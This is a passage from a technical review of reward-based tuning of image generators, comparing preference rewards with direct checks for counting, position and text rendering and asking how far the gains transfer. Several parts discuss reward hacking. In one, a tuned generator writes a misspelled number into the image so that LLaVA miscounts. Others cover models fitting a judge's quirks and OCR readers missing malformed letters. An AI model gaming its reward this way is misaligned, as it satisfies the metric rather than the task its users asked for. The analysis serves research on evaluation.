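The 61.5% is less impressive as an absolute result, because Passaro and colleagues measured 63.3% for the same generator without any tuning, under more usual settings. Su and colleagues used only 10 denoising steps and no guidance to make the starting point difficult. Their experiment shows that one reward improves composition much more than another, but not that it can raise a generator above its normal performance.

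### What remains unexplained

CrossPairs made a difference of more than 20 points when the reward model guided reinforcement learning, but only a small and inconsistent one when the reward model selected among finished images. Selection can only choose from images the original generator makes. Tuning changes the generator, which can keep moving towards whatever the image-only part rewards, and small errors in the reward can add up over many updates. This would also explain how ImageReward could improve counting by selection and lower it through DPO. But nobody has tested this explanation directly, for example by tracking the image-only part during training.

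On FLUX.1-Schnell, CLIP selected images slightly better than HPSv3 did, although it did much worse on the visual tests. It also beat PickScore and HPSv2, which are fine-tuned CLIP models, by about 4 points. CLIP may have done better here because it wasn't trained on preferences and so hadn't learned to favor attractive pictures. On SD-Turbo, however, it was the worst of the eight. Neither perception nor the image-only part alone explains both results.

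Even the improved reward model picks the wrong image in about a third of MJ-Bench pairs. Su and colleagues didn't vary the share of CrossPairs, so a larger share might help further or start to reduce accuracy in predicting people's choices.

The reward's weaknesses also can't explain why the five methods that Passaro and colleagues compared had such different effects at almost the same PickScore. The reward model had the same weaknesses in every run, so the difference must come from how each method changes the generator to raise the score.

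## When the reward checks the property directly, does the skill carry over to harder prompts?

Tuning on a reward that checks a skill directly has improved that skill far more than tuning on any general preference reward. In the best-documented experiment, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium went from 24% to 99% on GenEval's position prompts, while the best PickScore run with the same generator gained less than 5 points. Most of the improvement carried over to objects absent from tuning, less to larger counts, and even less to another benchmark with its own scorers. But GenEval's judge produced both the reward and the final score, so the 99% probably overstates how much better the generator became.

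### Two experiments from 2023

Huang and colleagues tested a simple form of this tuning, called GORS, alongside T2I-CompBench. They used Stable Diffusion 2 to generate several images for each training prompt, scored the images with the benchmark's own scorers, and discarded those below a threshold. They then trained the generator on the rest, multiplying each image's denoising error by its score so that better matches counted for more.

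Huang and colleagues had three raters score 50 images per category from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the prompt, then divided the scores by 5. The average rose from 0.35 to 0.46 for position, from 0.53 to 0.57 for counting and from 0.77 to 0.83 for colour. The gains are modest and the samples are small, but the ratings came from people rather than from the scorers that chose the training images.

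The tuned model's automatic score for colour was 0.72 on adjective-noun pairs from the training prompts and 0.54 on new ones. For texture it was 0.76 and 0.36, a much larger drop than the "slightly lower performance" that Huang and colleagues describe. The new pairs also tend to be less common, and there are no separate scores for the untuned model, so we can't tell how much of the gap existed before tuning.

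The number of training prompts also mattered. Tuning with only 25 prompts lowered the standard score on complex prompts from 0.339 to 0.260. The score was 0.333 with 700 training prompts and 0.350 with 1,400. This score agrees poorly with people's ratings, so only the large drop at 25 prompts is clear.

DDPO, an early reinforcement learning method, gave a more striking example of transfer. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues had a vision-language model, LLaVA, describe each image, and used the similarity between the description and the prompt as the reward. This is looser than a count or position check, but it still depends on what the picture shows. The training prompts combined 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes.

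The tuned model's images matched these prompts much better. They also matched prompts it hadn't trained on much better, such as "a capybara washing dishes" and "a duck taking an exam", but the only evidence for this is sample images. Black and colleagues measured transfer only for a different reward, an aesthetic score, which rose almost as much for new animals as for those used in training, and somewhat less for everyday objects.

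The same reward failed on counting. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number into the picture. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA read the lettering and gave a count of six, so the image got a high reward despite having the wrong number of turtles. A detector that counts boxes at least avoids this form of reward hacking, because lettering doesn't change the number of animals it detects.

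### Tuning on GenEval's own judge

Flow-GRPO uses that kind of detector. Liu and colleagues generated training prompts with GenEval's templates and scripts, then removed any that matched a test prompt or differed from one only in the order of the two objects. They included more prompts from the categories where the untuned generator was weakest, so 41% of the training prompts were about position and 29% were about counting.

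The reward for a counting prompt is

reward = 1 − |made − asked| / asked

For "a photo of four giraffes", an image with four giraffes gets 1, one with three or five gets 0.75, one with two gets 0.5, and one with eight gets 0. Suppose a group of four images shows two, three, three and six giraffes. An all-or-nothing check would give every image 0, so the model would learn nothing from them. The graded rewards are 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, which give advantages of −1, +1, +1 and −1. The model learns to prefer the closer counts, which may eventually lead it to produce four giraffes.

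The reward also gives partial credit on position and colour prompts. An image gets part of the reward for having the right number of each object, and the rest if the position or colour is also right. If the prompt asks for a bench left of a bear, an image with the bench on the right still scores higher than one without a bear.

Each group had 24 images, and training included the penalty for drifting from the original model. The update gives every denoising step the same credit for the finished image. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) points out that this ignores the early steps' larger role in the layout.

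The table shows the results by category, along with those of the separate run that held out 20 classes of object for testing.

| Category | Share of training prompts | GenEval, before | GenEval, after | New objects, before | New objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 41% | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Counting | 29% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Attribute binding | 18% | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
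| Colours | 6% | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Two objects | 6% | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Single object | 0% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Overall | | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Position accounts for about 40% of the overall gain on GenEval. Attribute binding has the lowest final score, although it started higher than position and counting. It had fewer than half as many training prompts as position, so this result doesn't show that binding is harder to learn.

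The comparison with PickScore tuning doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The PickScore runs were short and used ordinary user prompts, while Liu and colleagues trained on GenEval's own templates with 24 GPUs, and such runs often take thousands of GPU hours. Still, the difference between a 75-point gain on position and a 5-point gain with PickScore is too large to dismiss.

The learning method also mattered. Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with several alternatives, using the same reward and group size. The alternatives included training on the best image in each group and DPO on the best and worst images. GRPO did best by a large margin on the compositional task, followed by a version of DPO that collected new images from the updated generator every 40 steps.

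Other teams have since used the same method, with mixed success. In *OP-GRPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reused some of the best images from earlier in training, which brought the same generator to 0.96 in fewer steps. In *UniRL-Zero*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a weaker result with a different generator and 50,000 GenEval-style prompts. The overall score rose from 0.69 to 0.80. Counting rose from 0.62 to 0.80 and binding from 0.58 to 0.79, but position rose only from 0.32 to 0.35. A reward that checks the property directly therefore doesn't guarantee a large gain, even on the prompts it was designed for.

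### New objects, larger counts and another benchmark

Flow-GRPO's gains shrank fairly little when the objects changed. Because the starting scores differ, each gain is given here as a share of the possible improvement, which is 1 minus the starting score. On GenEval with familiar objects, tuning achieved 99% of the possible improvement on position, 90% on counting and 71% on binding. With new objects, it achieved 78%, 70% and 57%. The generator evidently learned something about "left of" and "three" that doesn't depend on particular nouns. However, the objects were new only to the tuning. The original generator had presumably seen them often in pretraining, and it drew single ones correctly 96% of the time.

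Larger counts were harder. Tuning the model on two to four objects raised its accuracy on five and six from 0.13 to 0.48, which is 40% of the possible improvement. That is a large gain for counts not used in tuning, but the model still got more than half of the images wrong.

The gain has at least two possible explanations. The model may have learned something general about matching a number word to a quantity. Or it may have learned to draw objects whole and well apart, so that its existing attempts at five or six more often produce exactly five or six separate objects. This second skill would also help the detector, which has trouble when objects of one kind overlap. A breakdown of the remaining errors would help separate these explanations, because a model that draws four giraffes whenever it is prompted for six has learned something different from one that draws five or seven.

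T2I-CompBench++ differs more from the training prompts, with many more nouns, somewhat freer wording, and relations and attributes that the reward never checked. Liu and colleagues used it to test the model from their main experiment, without further tuning.

| Category | Before | After | Room filled | Did the GenEval reward check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D position | 0.285 | 0.545 | 36% | yes |
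| Counting | 0.593 | 0.675 | 20% | yes, up to four |
| Colour binding | 0.799 | 0.838 | 19% | yes |
| 3D position | 0.374 | 0.447 | 12% | no |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 | 11% | no |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 | −4% | no |

The three skills that the reward checked improved most, and the others improved less or not at all, so transfer seems to weaken as skills become less similar to the rewarded ones. The score for non-spatial relations such as "holding" rose only from 0.315 to 0.320, but the CLIPScore used for that category barely separates good generators from bad ones.

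The percentages exaggerate how quickly transfer fades, because these scores aren't success rates, and detector errors can keep even a correct picture from getting full marks. Other generators may be a better reference point. The tuned model's 2D position score of 0.545 is far above the highest among the 11 models that Huang and colleagues benchmarked, which was 0.320, for Stable Diffusion 3. Its counting score is also higher than the best of theirs, 0.619 for FLUX.1, but by a much smaller margin.

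The scoring rules may account for part of the gain in 2D position, since both benchmarks favour a generator that places objects clearly apart. But this can't explain the seven-point gain in 3D position, where an object counts as in front of another only if it's at the right depth and the two bounding boxes overlap substantially. A generator that had only learned to spread objects out should have lost points there.

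Zhang and colleagues got very similar results with their version of the method, including 0.550 for 2D position and 0.682 for counting. They also tested an intermediate checkpoint of Flow-GRPO, where 2D position had made about half of its eventual gain but colour binding had fallen from 0.796 to 0.769. By the end of training, colour binding had risen to 0.838. A team that stopped at the intermediate checkpoint would have concluded that tuning for position harms colour.

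These results also contrast with the DPO experiment by Tong and colleagues, in which tuning on T2I-CompBench's scorers doubled the spatial score but didn't improve the position score on GenEval. Both rewards were direct checks, so the type of reward can't fully explain why one skill transferred and the other didn't. The learning method, the generator and the training prompts all differed.

None of these tests isolates the effect of longer prompts. T2I-CompBench++ has a category of complex prompts that mix several skills, but it isn't among the seven that Liu and colleagues report. Multiplying the GenEval accuracies for counting, binding and position, the same rough calculation as for PickScore tuning, gives the tuned generator an 81% chance of getting all three right, up from 6%. Using its accuracies for new objects instead gives 56%.

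Those estimates are probably too high, because they ignore crowding and rely on scores from the judge that the model trained on. Still, the improvement is large enough that a substantial part should carry over to moderately longer prompts. This is much less certain at ten atoms, because those prompts combine larger counts with crowding, and the model still got the count wrong half the time when asked for five or six objects and nothing else.

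### What a score of 0.95 means

A GenEval score of 0.95 means GenEval's judge accepted about 95% of the images, averaged over the categories. For most generators, this judge is too strict. *EPIC* (2026), which steers a generator while it makes each image, includes a check of 227 images that the judge had failed, and GPT-5.5 rated 190 of them (84%) as satisfying the prompt. This check covered only failed images, so it can't show how often the judge passes a wrong one, but it shows that failures near the top of the scale are often the judge's mistakes.

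This makes 0.95 a surprisingly high score. The audit by Kamath and colleagues implies that the judge accepted at most 92% of Qwen-Image's correct pictures, even with rewritten prompts, so a flawless generator that drew in the same style would score no more than about 0.92. To reach 0.95, the tuned model must be drawing pictures that are easier for the judge to recognize as correct.

Clear outlines and well-separated objects aren't necessarily bad, since they also make a count easier for people to verify. But the judge tends to fail objects whose bounding boxes overlap, so a model that scores 0.99 on position has probably learned to put a suitcase well below the table, which looks stranger but is more likely to pass. The reward doesn't distinguish a model that has learned what "under" means from one that has only learned what the program accepts.

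GORS provides some evidence about how much such effects matter. Huang and colleagues repeated their tuning with a different set of networks as the reward, but kept the benchmark's usual scorers as the judge. If the first version had mostly learned the quirks of its scorers, the second should have gained much less. The gains were similar for most skills: 13.5 points instead of 15.4 on colour, 3.8 instead of 4.7 on 2D position, and 2.7 instead of 2.5 on counting. The exceptions were shape, where the gain fell from 5.6 points to 3.3, and 3D position, where it fell from 3.4 to 0.7.

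People's ratings mostly agreed. For colour, the average was 0.83 with either reward. For 2D position, it rose from 0.35 before tuning to 0.46 with the original reward and 0.45 with the other one, but the gain on shape disappeared. However, GORS trained for one round on selected images and optimised its reward much less strongly than Flow-GRPO did. Longer optimisation gives a generator more opportunity to fit the quirks of one particular reward.

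The T2I-CompBench++ result is the best evidence that Flow-GRPO's gains don't come only from quirks of GenEval's detector, because that benchmark uses a different detector and a question-answering model. The gains on T2I-CompBench++ are considerably smaller than those on GenEval, and the available results don't show how much of the difference comes from harder prompts and how much from the change of judge. Human ratings of the tuned images on both kinds of prompt would separate the two effects.

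### Image quality with and without the penalty

A detector doesn't measure how attractive a picture is, so tuning a generator only on the detector's output doesn't reward attractive pictures. Liu and colleagues measured the side effects on DrawBench with five automatic scores. Both tuned versions in the table reach 0.95 on GenEval.

| Version | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
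|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| Tuned, no penalty | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| Tuned, with penalty | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |

Every score fell without the penalty. With it, the two measures of pure image quality fell slightly, and the three preference scores rose. ImageReward and UnifiedReward may have risen because the images matched their prompts better, since DrawBench includes prompts about counting and composition. So tuning on direct checks can also improve general preference scores a little.

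Black and colleagues used no penalty. To protect image quality, they picked the last version before the images visibly deteriorated, and they cite earlier work suggesting that a penalty may do no more than stopping early does. Liu and colleagues disagree. In their training curves, the version with the penalty learns more slowly but eventually reaches the same accuracy as the version without it, with its image quality intact. Stopping the version without the penalty early would have meant lower accuracy. They acknowledge that some prompts lead to reward hacking even with the penalty.

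Tuning on a direct check doesn't always make image quality collapse, so the penalty may not be necessary for every generator. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) tunes FUDOKI, a discrete flow model from a related family, on the GenEval reward without any penalty. The model reached 0.93, while five quality and preference scores on DrawBench rose and the aesthetic score fell only slightly. This result doesn't contradict the one for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, because the difference could come from the generator, the learning method or the amount of training.

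### New ability or greater reliability?

A generator that puts the bench on the correct side 24% of the time can already draw the scene. Tuning might only make it do so more consistently, or it might let it draw scenes that the original couldn't draw at all. If tuning only improves consistency, it will help little on harder prompts where the original never succeeds.

One way to find out is to give the untuned model more attempts. If each image is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n images is correct is

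1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.24, the chance that at least one image is correct reaches 99% at 17 images. So a perfect selector choosing among 17 images from the untuned model would match the tuned model's single attempt on position. For counts of five and six, where p is 0.13, five images would be enough to match the tuned model's 48%. Tuning could have produced these averages without adding any new ability.

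The same average could also mean that the untuned model always succeeds on 24% of the position prompts and never on the rest. In that case, more attempts would not help, and a rise to 99% would require a new ability on three-quarters of the prompts. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. A proper comparison would draw many images per prompt from both models and count the prompts on which each model succeeds at least once, preferably with a judge that neither model trained on.

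GRPO can only reinforce differences among images that the generator actually makes, which favours the reliability explanation. Zhang and colleagues note that learning stalls on prompts that are too hard. The untuned generator also does far better on position when a language model rewrites the prompts, so it evidently had much of the ability before tuning.

The best evidence for something more is the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike" from the DDPO experiment. The original model never succeeded on it, and Black and colleagues argue that training on that prompt alone would probably not have helped. Results improved because the model was also trained on prompts about other animals riding bikes. The formula for the ideal tuned model does not account for this kind of learning across prompts.

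It is debatable how new this ability was. The original model could draw dolphins and bikes, and it could put some other animals on bikes, so the tuned model combined familiar parts in a way that had previously failed. The reward was also graded, so the model could have learned from differences in score between failed pictures of the dolphin. But combining familiar parts correctly is most of the task in compositional prompts. If tuning can spread that skill from easy combinations to ones that always failed, it matters little to users whether the result is called a new ability.

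Flow-GRPO's gains on five and six objects also came without any reward for those counts, so they must have spread from the smaller ones. The untuned model already got 13% of the fives and sixes right, so the gains don't show that it lacked the ability, but they do show that improvement isn't confined to the rewarded prompts.

Some initial success doesn't guarantee improvement, either. The generator in *UniRL-Zero* started at 32% on position, higher than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but gained only 3 points from a similar reward, even though by the reliability argument it had more correct images to learn from. In a second version, the language model attached to the generator first wrote a more detailed prompt, and training improved the writing and the drawing together. Position then reached 50%. The second version also had some preliminary training on detailed prompts, so the added text may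 not explain the whole gain. But the result fits the earlier one with rewritten prompts, and suggests that for this generator part of the difficulty was turning a short phrase into a layout, which rewarding the finished picture did little to fix.

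## Does text rendering follow the same pattern?

Text rendering mostly behaves like counting and position. A reward that checks spelling directly produces a large gain, but the gain shrinks on longer passages, and extending it to a new script seems to require training data in that script. The main difference is that PickScore, which did little for position, also improves spelling somewhat, even in a run that made the same generator worse at composition. The spelling check is imperfect, because the programs that read the lettering often miss malformed letters.

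### Scoring the spelling

To score rendered text, a text reader (an optical character recognition program, or OCR) first transcribes the lettering in the picture. Another program then computes the edit distance between the transcript and the target. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Liu and colleagues used this reward in Flow-GRPO's text experiment:

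reward = max(1 − edit distance / target length, 0)

Suppose the prompt specifies "GRAND OPENING" and the picture shows "GRAND OPNEING". Two substitutions fix the word, and the target has 13 characters including the space, so the reward is 1 − 2/13, or about 0.85. Correcting a very long or very wrong transcript can take more edits than the target has characters, and the maximum keeps the reward from going below zero.

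The text reward gives partial credit, as the graded counting reward does, so GRPO can learn from a group in which every sign contains a mistake. *DiffusionRVGE* (2026) places the text reward between PickScore, which changes smoothly with the image, and GenEval's check, which stays flat over many small changes and then jumps.

Liu and colleagues also report the average reward on test prompts as the text accuracy. This measure is more like atom-level than prompt-level accuracy. On 13-character signs, an accuracy of 0.92 could mean that 92% of the signs are perfect and the rest are unreadable, or that every sign has one wrong letter.

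### From 0.59 to 0.92

For this experiment, GPT-4o wrote 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts. The prompts are more varied than the template Liu and colleagues give, 'A sign that says "…"'. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two sets, and its examples include a medicine label, a typewritten page, a beach towel and a hologram, with texts of two to seven words. The results therefore cover many surfaces, but they don't test transfer to new ones, because the training and test prompts came from the same source.

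Tuning raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92 with the penalty for drifting and to 0.93 without it. The gain with the penalty is 80% of the possible improvement, about the same share as the GenEval run achieved for position with new objects.

The penalty again protected image quality. On DrawBench, DeQA fell from 4.07 to 3.66 and ImageReward from 0.87 to 0.58 without the penalty. With it, DeQA was nearly unchanged at 4.06 and ImageReward rose to 0.95. The damage without the penalty was milder than in the GenEval run, where DeQA fell to 2.77. Perhaps this is because rendering a few words on a label constrains less of the picture, whereas the GenEval reward depends on all the main objects.

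Text also takes less training. Zheng and colleagues repeated the Flow-GRPO runs without guidance, which normally strengthens the prompt's influence. Text accuracy reached 0.96 after 1,000 iterations, while GenEval took 4,000 to reach 0.97. Their method, DiffusionNFT, adds noise to finished images and trains the generator towards the high-reward ones and away from the low-reward ones. It needed 150 iterations for text and about 1,000 for GenEval. The graded reward may explain some of this difference, but GenEval also covers several skills at once. The text reward came close to 1 within 100 iterations but then became unstable, so Zheng and colleagues had to slow the updates of the model that generates the training images.

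### Longer passages and several pieces of text

Image generators render a few words much more accurately than a full poster of text. *OneIG-Bench* (2025) groups 200 English text prompts by prompt length and reports both the share of correct words and the share of images in which all the text is correct. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, word accuracy fell from 75% on short prompts to 51% on long ones, and the share of fully correct images fell from 43% to 0.5%. For Seedream 3.0, a commercial generator from ByteDance, word accuracy fell from 89% to 69% and the share of fully correct images from 70% to 11%.

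This is the same gap as the one between atoms and whole prompts, but mistakes cluster much more here. Generators that write almost nothing correctly need nearly 300 edits on the long prompts, so the target texts probably have around 300 characters, or 50 words. If each word independently had a 69% chance of being right, fewer than one passage in a million would be perfect, but Seedream got about one in nine perfect. Differences in text length between prompts presumably explain some of this, but passages also seem to come out either almost entirely right or badly wrong.

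Two other benchmarks separate the number of texts from their length. CVTG-2K, from *Investigating Text Insulation and Attention Mechanisms for Complex Visual Text Generation* (2025), asks for two to five pieces of text in one image, with about 39 characters in total. LongText-Bench, from *X-Omni* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has 160 prompts for things like posters and slides, and its target texts average about 120 characters.

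In *TextPecker*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tuned three generators with Flow-GRPO's method and evaluated them on all three benchmarks. Their English training prompts came from TextAtlas5M, a collection of images with dense text, so their tuning was broader than that of Liu and colleagues, who used short texts. The table shows each benchmark's own score, from 0 to 1. The last column gives the scores with a second reward, which also penalises malformed letters.

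| Generator | Benchmark | Untuned | Edit-distance reward | TextPecker reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | OneIG-Bench | 0.441 | 0.572 | 0.581 |
| | CVTG-2K | 0.368 | 0.513 | 0.596 |
| | LongText-Bench | 0.296 | 0.295 | 0.344 |
| FLUX.1-dev | OneIG-Bench | 0.567 | 0.754 | 0.845 |
| | CVTG-2K | 0.491 | 0.778 | 0.777 |
| | LongText-Bench | 0.613 | 0.736 | 0.811 |
| Qwen-Image | OneIG-Bench | 0.871 | 0.986 | 0.990 |
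| | CVTG-2K | 0.834 | 0.893 | 0.899 |
| | LongText-Bench | 0.935 | 0.949 | 0.945 |

With the edit-distance reward, every generator gained least on long passages. FLUX.1-dev achieved 56% of the possible improvement on CVTG-2K and 32% on LongText-Bench. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium achieved 23% on CVTG-2K and none on LongText-Bench. The reward evidently helped more with several pieces of text in one image than with one long passage. OneIG-Bench uses a different text reader from the reward's, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, so the gains don't come only from quirks of the reward's reader.

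Crowding probably makes long passages harder to render, as it does for objects. Zhu and colleagues generated all their images at 512 by 512 pixels. LongText-Bench's longest target has 482 characters, so even if the text filled the whole picture, each character would get a square only about 23 pixels wide. But FLUX.1-dev improved at the same resolution, so crowding can't fully explain why Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium didn't.

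Training on long texts is the obvious remedy. Geng and colleagues drew 10,000 text-heavy prompts from each of five length ranges, so that short texts wouldn't dominate. They added 130,000 other prompts and tuned an autoregressive generator on a combination of a text reward, HPSv2, UnifiedReward and a vision-language model's rating of how well the image fit the prompt. The tuned model scored 0.90 on the English half of LongText-Bench, compared with 0.96 for GPT-4o. Because the training also used other prompts and several rewards, it isn't clear how much the even spread of lengths contributed.

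The same experiment offers some evidence on whether tuning adds ability or only reliability. The tuned model's average reward soon passed what the earlier model achieved with best-of-n selection. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the generator having two separately trained parts, a language model that plans the image and a diffusion model that draws it. In their account, tuning taught the language model to produce plans that the diffusion model could draw well. This explanation may not apply to generators without such a split. The comparison also used the mixed reward, so it doesn't show that spelling alone passed the best-of-n level.

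*TextAlign* (2026) showed weaker transfer. It tuned FLUX with a different text reward and tested it on 500 prompts from an older benchmark, MARIO-Eval. The share of exactly correct images rose from 10.0% to 12.4%, a gain of only 12 images, which could be due to chance.

### Another script

How well a generator renders English text is a poor guide to how well it renders Chinese. On LongText-Bench, the untuned FLUX.1-dev scores 0.607 in English and 0.005 in Chinese, and even GPT-4o drops from 0.956 to 0.619. A new English word reuses 26 familiar letters, but Chinese has over 8,000 common characters, each with its own arrangement of strokes, and a generator that hasn't learned them can't build them from parts it already draws well. A new word is therefore a new combination, in the sense used for counting and position, while a new script is closer to a set of objects the generator has never seen.

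Partial credit doesn't help much when every image in a group scores close to zero, because the small differences between them are mostly accidental. Geng and colleagues added Chinese data partway through the reinforcement learning, and the resulting Chinese model scored 0.814. Qwen-Image was the only model that Zhu and colleagues tuned on Chinese. It already scored 0.920 in Chinese on LongText-Bench, and the edit-distance reward raised this to 0.967. After the tuning in *TextAlign*, Z-Image-Turbo scored 0.94 in English and 0.90 in Chinese.

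None of these figures isolates transfer between scripts. Doing so would require taking a generator that already writes some Chinese, tuning it on English text alone, and measuring its Chinese score before and after.

### Effects between text and the other skills

Zheng and colleagues also tested the released Flow-GRPO models on the skills they hadn't been tuned for. The last row of the table shows their own model, which they tuned on five rewards (the three listed plus HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore) and ran without guidance.

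| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 |
| GenEval's check | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 |
| Text reward | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 |
| PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 |
| Five rewards | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 |

Tuning on PickScore raised text accuracy by 9 points and lowered GenEval by 9. The text gain is about a quarter of the gain from the direct check. The GenEval loss is larger than any in Passaro and colleagues' comparison of five methods, although this run was much longer and used a different method.

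The same contrast appeared when training started without guidance. In that setting, the untuned model scores 0.12 on text accuracy and 0.24 on GenEval. PickScore tuning raised text accuracy to 0.60 with Flow-GRPO and 0.64 with DiffusionNFT, slightly above the untuned model with guidance. It raised GenEval scores to only 0.54 and 0.53, respectively, well below the untuned model's 0.63 with guidance.

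One possible reason PickScore helps with spelling but not with composition is that people can often see that lettering is wrong without reading the prompt. A garbled word makes a picture look defective, much as a malformed hand does, so even the part of the reward that depends only on the image can penalise it. A picture of five giraffes looks wrong only to someone who knows the prompt asked for four. If this explanation is right, PickScore should help less with a beautifully lettered sign that says "GRAND CLOSING" when the prompt asked for different words. The evidence that HPSv2 helps with spelling is weaker, since Geng and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues used it only in mixtures that also contained a text reward.

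Tuning on either of the two direct checks, GenEval and text accuracy, had a smaller effect on the other. GenEval tuning raised text accuracy by 7 points and text tuning raised GenEval by 3, but neither gain was consistent. Without guidance, the GenEval-tuned models scored only 0.30 (Flow-GRPO) and 0.36 (DiffusionNFT) on text accuracy, far below the untuned model's 0.59 with guidance. The model that DiffusionNFT tuned on text scored 0.54 on GenEval even with guidance turned back on, 9 points below the untuned model. Training a generator to place objects evidently doesn't teach it to spell, and text tuning can make it less accurate with objects.

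One model can still learn both. Zheng and colleagues trained theirs in stages, starting with 800 iterations on the general rewards, which stayed in the mixture throughout. They then ran stages with the GenEval reward, with one more general stage between them, and used the final 100 iterations for text. The final model scored within a point of the specialised Flow-GRPO models on both GenEval and text, so the last stage can't have erased much of what the model had already learned. But each stage used its own prompts, and the two skills were tested separately. Neither test contains anything like a prompt for three red signs with a different word on each, which would need both skills in one picture.

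Zhu and colleagues also got large text gains in a later experiment that included general rewards. They gave the edit-distance reward 70% of the weight and split the rest between PickScore and an aesthetic score, because tuning on text alone had made the pictures less attractive. On their own combined test set, FLUX.1-dev's score for matching the target words rose from 0.33 to 0.74.

### Malformed letters

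All these text scores depend on the text reader, which can make mistakes that favour the generator. Developers train text readers to recover the intended words from blurred or partly hidden writing. This is useful for a photographed receipt, but it means that a reader may transcribe "OPENING" even when the "E" is missing a bar. The reward is then 1, although anyone looking at the sign can see the flaw. A reader may also skip a smear of letter-like shapes altogether. This still lowers the reward if the smear replaces a required word, but not if it is surplus text under a correct heading.

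Zhu and colleagues tested how well existing models detect such flaws. Each model transcribed generated text and marked the malformed characters. An answer counted as right if the number of marks was between 0.7 and 1.43 times the true number. They report F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the flaws and gives few false alarms. On whole English images, GPT-5 scored 0.17, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.11, and PP-OCRv5, a widely used text reader, scored 0.

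The alternative, TextPecker, is a vision-language model fine-tuned on about 1.4 million examples. Annotators marked malformed characters in generated images, and a program made further examples by deleting, swapping or adding strokes in Chinese characters. The version that supplied the reward scored 0.86 in English and 0.93 in Chinese, but it was trained on the same kinds of data as the test. On images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which wasn't among the generators in the training data, a TextPecker model scored 0.75, and 0.57 when the lettering was extremely stylised. Decorative fonts distort letters by design, so the line between style and error isn't always clear.

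The TextPecker reward averages two scores. One matches the words in the picture to the target words and penalises missing or extra ones. The other covers the shapes of the letters:

letter quality = 1 − 5 × malformed characters / all characters, with a minimum of 0

The factor of 5 gives rare flaws more weight. The next table applies both rewards to the earlier sign, assuming that a marked letter also counts as one edit in the word score.

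| Lettering | Edit-distance reward | TextPecker reward |
|---|---|---|
| GRAND OPENING, well formed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GRAND OPNEING, well formed | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| GRAND OPENING, one malformed letter that the reader guesses | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The new reward corrects the blind spot, but it penalizes one malformed letter more than two swapped ones. Whether that is right depends on how the image will be used. On a poster, many people would probably mind the swapped letters more.

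In the benchmark results above, TextPecker clearly beat the edit-distance reward in four of the nine comparisons and was within a point of it in the other five. Those scores come from the benchmarks' own readers, so they are more convincing than the letter-quality scores, which TextPecker assigned to models trained on it.

Even TextPecker's own measurements suggest that the edit-distance reward's failure to detect most malformed letters does limited harm to English text. On Zhu and colleagues' combined test set, TextPecker classified 33% of FLUX.1-dev's characters as malformed before tuning, 2.4% after tuning on the edit-distance reward and 1.2% after tuning on TextPecker. The edit-distance reward still removed nearly all the malformed letters, presumably because well-formed letters are also easier to read correctly. The better reader seems to matter more for Qwen-Image in Chinese, where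 the edit-distance reward lowered the malformed share only from 6.7% to 4.7%, while TextPecker lowered it to 2.7%.

Some of TextPecker's advantage also comes from comparing text word by word, rather than from how it handles malformed letters. With FLUX.1-dev, the score for matching the target words was 0.60 after tuning on the ordinary reward and 0.72 with the full TextPecker reward. Switching to word-by-word comparison while keeping the old reader accounted for about a third of that difference.

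The benchmarks have the same blind spot. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on a family of generators, notes that its fast version scores high on LongText-Bench despite visible flaws in dense text, which the slower base version renders better. The benchmark is also close to saturation for strong models, according to *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a test whose shortest passage has 444 characters. To address the blind spot, Liang and colleagues added TextPecker's legibility score to the usual edit-distance measures in WeGenBench. This makes WeGenBench better at detecting malformed letters, but a generator tuned on TextPecker would again be tested with the same scorer that supplied its reward.

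## Which changes to rewards and training prompts extend the gains?

Tuning on GenEval's own check raises GenEval scores a lot, but it made at least one generator much worse at following long prompts. Scoring each requirement of a prompt separately and training on longer, more varied prompts both help with this problem. Applying the reward to the relevant part of the picture helps a little more, and ordering the prompts by difficulty perhaps does too. Rewriting the prompts can also raise scores a lot, though some of that gain comes from the language model that rewrites them.

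### A separate advantage for each atom

Yu and Lu designed CAST to keep atom scores separate because averaging them can give the same reward to images with different errors. For example, if a prompt asks for three cows to the left of a bench, an image with three cows on the wrong side would get the same reward as an image with two cows on the correct side.

Its training prompts come from scene graphs, in which each node is an object with its count and attributes, and each arrow between two nodes is a relation. A program samples a random graph and turns it into a sentence. It then writes a question for every atom and records which words of the prompt express that atom, so the full list of atoms is known before any image is generated.

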